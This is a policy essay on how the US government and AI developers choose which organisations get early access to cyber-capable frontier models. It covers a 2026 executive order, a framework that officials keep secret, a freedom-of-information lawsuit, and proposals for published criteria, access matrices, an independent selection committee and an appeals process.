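Until mid-2026, American developers chose their own early users, although the White House had objected to Anthropic's plans in April. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would work roughly like this:

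1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to have early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

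A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The difference matters if Anthropic was right in June that rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that time before most defenders could start work. A 30-day wait uses a twelfth to a sixth, and defenders lose less if officials spend it finding and reporting flaws.

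The order doesn't define a trusted partner or explain how to become one. Elsewhere, it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These are sensible organisations to help, but the order doesn't give them a claim to be trusted partners. It also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

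### Approved customers

The government started approving customers before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that there were roughly 20 of these customers and that OpenAI didn't name any.

OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default" and expected to release Sol more widely within weeks. It said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI had tested Sol, so its view deserves some weight. But it had a commercial interest in a wide release, and it conceded that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially when people combined it with other tools.

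The government cleared more than 100 American institutions for Mythos 5 on the same day, about five times as many, even though Mythos 5 has some safeguards deliberately lifted. Officials may have had a good reason, such as trust in the vetting of security partners that Anthropic had been doing since April. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing users company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Judging the June approvals as a finished system would be a little harsh, since the order had given officials until August to design one. But her complaint became harder to dismiss as the summer went on.

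In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

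Both accounts could be true. A developer might freely choose to take part, and officials might then decide which of its customers get the model. But Anthropic had lost the use of two models to an export order only five weeks earlier, which might make any developer hesitate to refuse to take part.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Three people familiar with the policy said it wouldn't cover models whose files anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). That exemption would make sense for choosing early users, since a developer can't limit access to a model once people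 have their own copies.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The exemption may explain why officials didn't invite open-source developers, but those developers can't confirm that they are exempt because they haven't read the framework. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Two days later, CBS News (2026) reported that it was still secret.

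Companies that wanted early access also didn't know the entry conditions. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Without knowing the conditions, a company can't tell whether to improve its security, hire a lobbyist or give up. Secrecy therefore favours firms that already have contacts in Washington, even if officials don't intend it.

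Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the participants' names and the legal basis for the scheme. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing who gets a powerful technology without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

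The government's letter of 30 October at least listed what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework took up seven pages, and a draft executive order that discussed legal authority another seven. The other 46 pages were messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the partners officials had cleared for early access.

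The government said it withheld those messages because it had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. If this was the whole process, a rural hospital that had never bought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably not have been considered. Government approval could then remove names from a developer's list, but it couldn't add organisations that the developer had overlooked.

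There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A list of partners would help thieves pick targets, and the exact test for a covered model might tell a foreign intelligence service what the NSA can measure. But an entry condition that a partner must, say, supply power or water to at least 100,000 people would be of almost no use to an attacker. The government nevertheless claimed it couldn't separate out a single passage for release.

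Nothing suggests that the framework was public by early December, or that a court had ruled on the government's reasons for withholding it. Officials still had a say in access, including through the joint reviews for Anthropic's least restricted cyber tier.

### What developers and governments each bring

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. It has run the tests, can see how users behave, and can close an account within minutes. But it also wants to make money. Kembery and Reed point out that a company might prefer a form of access that brings in more paying customers even if it also helps malicious users. Commercial interest can therefore lead a developer to grant access too freely as well as unfairly.

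A government has intelligence about hackers and front companies that no developer could collect. It also answers to voters, so it has a better claim than a developer to decide how much risk the public should bear. That claim would be stronger if Congress had passed a law setting up the scheme, and it doesn't extend to people in other countries.

Governments have political interests too. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. There is no public evidence that officials later denied a bank or hospital access because it was Anthropic's customer, but secret criteria would make that very hard to detect. The government also competes with applicants for computing capacity, and this competition was one of its concerns about Mythos Preview in April.

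The table judges both kinds of selection, as they worked in late 2026, against Daniels and Sabin's conditions.

| Condition | Selection by developers | Selection by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Partly met. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of the evidence they ask for, but not their approval rates or how they choose between eligible applicants | Mostly unmet. The aims of the order are public, but the framework and the approved partners are secret |
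| Relevance | Partly met. Identity, security and intended use are relevant, but outsiders can't rule out favouritism towards large customers | Unclear. Protecting critical infrastructure is relevant, but outsiders can't check whether officials chose on that basis |
| Revision and appeals | Weak. Anthropic lets cyber applicants reapply after seven days, but neither company describes an appeal to a new reviewer | Apparently unmet. The government has published no way to appeal, and the order creates no enforceable right |
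| Enforcement | Weak. No outside body checks how the companies choose | Weak so far. Congress and the courts could step in, but neither has made officials publish their criteria |

Developers did somewhat better than the government in 2026, mainly because an applicant to Anthropic or OpenAI could at least find a form and a list of requirements. But the government's selection may be easier to improve, because the government is subject to a freedom of information law that doesn't apply to Anthropic. Protect Democracy could use that law to make the government list 30 hidden records and justify withholding each one.

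Joint selection by the developer and the government can be worse than selection by either one alone if nobody knows who decided what. The developer could blame officials for a refusal that it made for commercial reasons, and officials could reply that the developer never submitted the applicant's name. A hospital that was refused wouldn't know where to complain. Responsibility would be clearer if the developer judged whether an applicant can use and protect the model, and the government could object if it knew of a specific threat. Choosing among the applicants who pass both checks requires neither the developer's technical knowledge nor classified information, so somebody else could do it.

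### Publishing the rules

The four Comcast employees who wrote for Aspen Digital want early access to follow the example of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under that practice, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately and gives the affected organisation time to fix it. Everybody can read the rules, although the flaws themselves stay secret for a while. Their public framework for early access would answer five questions:

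- Who is eligible?
- What do participants have to do in return?
- In what order do organisations get access, and how does the programme grow?
- Who brings the parties together?
- Who defines the rules, including the penalties for misuse?

They also suggest that organisations should be eligible if their disruption would endanger national security, the economy or public safety, or if their technology makes them especially well placed to find important flaws. Participants would have to handle the model securely and share lessons promptly. Access would widen in phases, so that repairs could begin before the model was widely available.

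Publishing answers to these questions would fix much of what went wrong in September, when companies didn't know how to become trusted partners. But none of the five questions covers how a refused applicant can appeal. The proposed penalties apply to participants who misuse the model, with no comparable penalty for a developer or official who ignores the criteria.

The choice of convener also needs care. Aspen Digital suggests, among others, a national telecommunications advisory committee and the councils that represent each critical industry. Two of the four writers have held roles in such bodies. These groups know a great deal about infrastructure, but they are unlikely to include volunteers who maintain free software or towns with one part-time technician.

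For the American scheme, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A supplier of control software to 500 water companies, for example, could qualify because of that work, whether or not it was already a developer's customer. The institute would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, so officials with classified knowledge would still influence the criteria.

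The Federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, since limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. The proposal concerns judging models, but the same separation would be useful in judging applicants, because nobody else can catch mistakes when officials write the criteria and also apply them in secret.

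### The access assessment matrix

Kembery and Reed want each developer to adopt a responsible access policy, which would explain how the developer decides who gets what kind of access. The policy would include an access assessment matrix, a table with styles of access on one axis and groups of users on the other. The entries below are invented.

| Style of access | General public | Verified security teams | Outside evaluators |
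|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with full safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, with cyber safeguards loosened | No | Yes, with monitoring | Yes |
| Further training of the model | No | No | Yes, on the developer's servers |
| A downloadable copy | No | No | No |

Before filling in an entry, the developer would test what the model can do with that style of access and assess what that group of users might do with it. The developer would also commit in advance to conditions for widening or withdrawing access. Kembery and Reed urge the most caution about downloadable copies.

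A matrix like this would help refused applicants understand their position. For example, a security team that asked to train the model further could see that the developer refuses this to all security teams, so sending more references would not help. The team could still challenge the rule itself. Kembery and Reed suggest that a report on each access decision explain what would have to change for the developer to decide differently, which would tell the team what to argue.

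The matrix only determines who is eligible. If 300 verified security teams qualify for loosened safeguards and the developer can take 100, the matrix doesn't show which to choose. The groups also need precise definitions. In 2024, Kembery and Reed noted that OpenAI's safety framework would restrict dangerous models to trusted parties without giving criteria for who counted as one. Two years later, the US government's "trusted partners" also lacked a precise definition.

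Kembery and Reed warn that a badly run policy could reduce support for legislation without making access more responsible. A developer could publish a matrix and quietly make exceptions for organizations it favors, so someone outside the company needs to be able to compare the matrix with the developer's actual decisions.

### An independent committee

An independent committee could choose among applicants who have passed the developer's checks. It might have nine members, including security engineers, people who run hospitals and utilities, a maintainer of free software, and someone who represents the public. None should have a financial stake in a developer or an applicant. Each developer that uses the committee could pay a fixed fee, so that none could punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the committee's funding.

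The committee would set the weights before applications opened and judge applications without names where possible, as the committee for Janssen's cancer drug did. An AI developer could keep the final decision, as Janssen did, but it should have to publish how often it overruled the committee and for what kinds of reasons. Otherwise it could follow the committee's advice on unimportant cases and ignore it whenever a large customer was involved.

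The work would be manageable. If 300 applicants qualified for 100 places, and three members each spent 20 minutes on every file, the committee would need 300 hours. Split among nine members, that is about 33 hours each, or roughly one working week.

The committee's members could decide who gets access without understanding the model as well as its developer does, as long as the developer gave them a reliable description of what the model does well and which kinds of organisation could use it. They wouldn't need access themselves, so the committee would add little to the risk of a leak, though it would have to protect the applicants' files.

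A more serious objection is that nobody elected the committee. Its members might be experts from similar backgrounds who undervalue unfamiliar applicants, and firms would certainly try to lobby them. Congress could give such a body legal authority, set its aims and require it to report each year. Until then, a developer could voluntarily accept the committee's decisions. That would be better than choosing alone, but the developer could withdraw as soon as the committee became inconvenient.

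### How a refusal could work

A hypothetical company with 40 employees makes control software for water utilities and applies for one of 100 places in a scheme that promises decisions within 10 days. The committee has already published its scoring system: up to 40 points for the number of people protected, up to 40 for how much the model would reduce the risk of an attack, and up to 20 for the applicant's ability to repair what it finds. The lowest score to win a place turns out to be 70.

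1. On day 10, the company gets a refusal. The letter confirms that it passed vetting but scored only 58: 10 for people protected, 32 for reducing risk and 16 for making repairs. The reviewers gave a low score for people protected because they found only 12 utilities among its customers.
2. The company sees the mistake. It has 12 direct customers, but resellers have installed its software at another 480 utilities. It has five days to appeal, and sends the resellers' contracts on day 13.
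3. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision checks the contracts and raises the score for people protected from 10 to 26. The total is now 74.
4. On day 18, the company gets one of five places that the committee had held back for successful appeals. Any that remain after the last appeal go to the next applicants on the list.

The company starts eight days later than the other winners. If the public version comes out nine weeks after applications open, as Fable 5 did after Glasswing began, the company still has about six and a half weeks with the model before the public release. If the process had not provided reasons for decisions or a way to appeal them, 492 utilities would have gone without the repairs because a reviewer misread a customer list.

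The appeal could also have failed if the new reviewer had found that most of the resellers' customers never install updates, because the company's repairs would then protect few of them. In that case, the company would have known what to work on before the next round, and the developer could have offered to scan the company's software in the meantime.

A refusal on security grounds is harder to explain, because the details could show criminals how to avoid detection next time. The refusal letter could name only the general problem, such as unconfirmed identity or weak account security, which is usually enough for an honest applicant to respond.

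When the government objects because of classified intelligence, even that may be impossible. A reviewer with a security clearance, from outside the agency that objected, could read the file and check that the objection concerned this applicant rather than a quarrel with the developer or a trade dispute. The applicant still couldn't answer evidence it hadn't seen, so its appeal would be weaker than the software company's. The committee could at least publish how many such objections the government made and how many the reviewer rejected.

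Appeals may also favour applicants with lawyers. Suppose the committee wrongly refuses 20 banks and 20 small suppliers, and 15 banks appeal but only five suppliers do. Even if every appeal succeeds, three-quarters of the corrected mistakes will benefit banks. A short form and a named person to call would help the suppliers. The committee should also have a new reviewer rescore a random sample of refusals from applicants who didn't appeal. If many were wrong, it could recheck the rest before filling the places it had held back.
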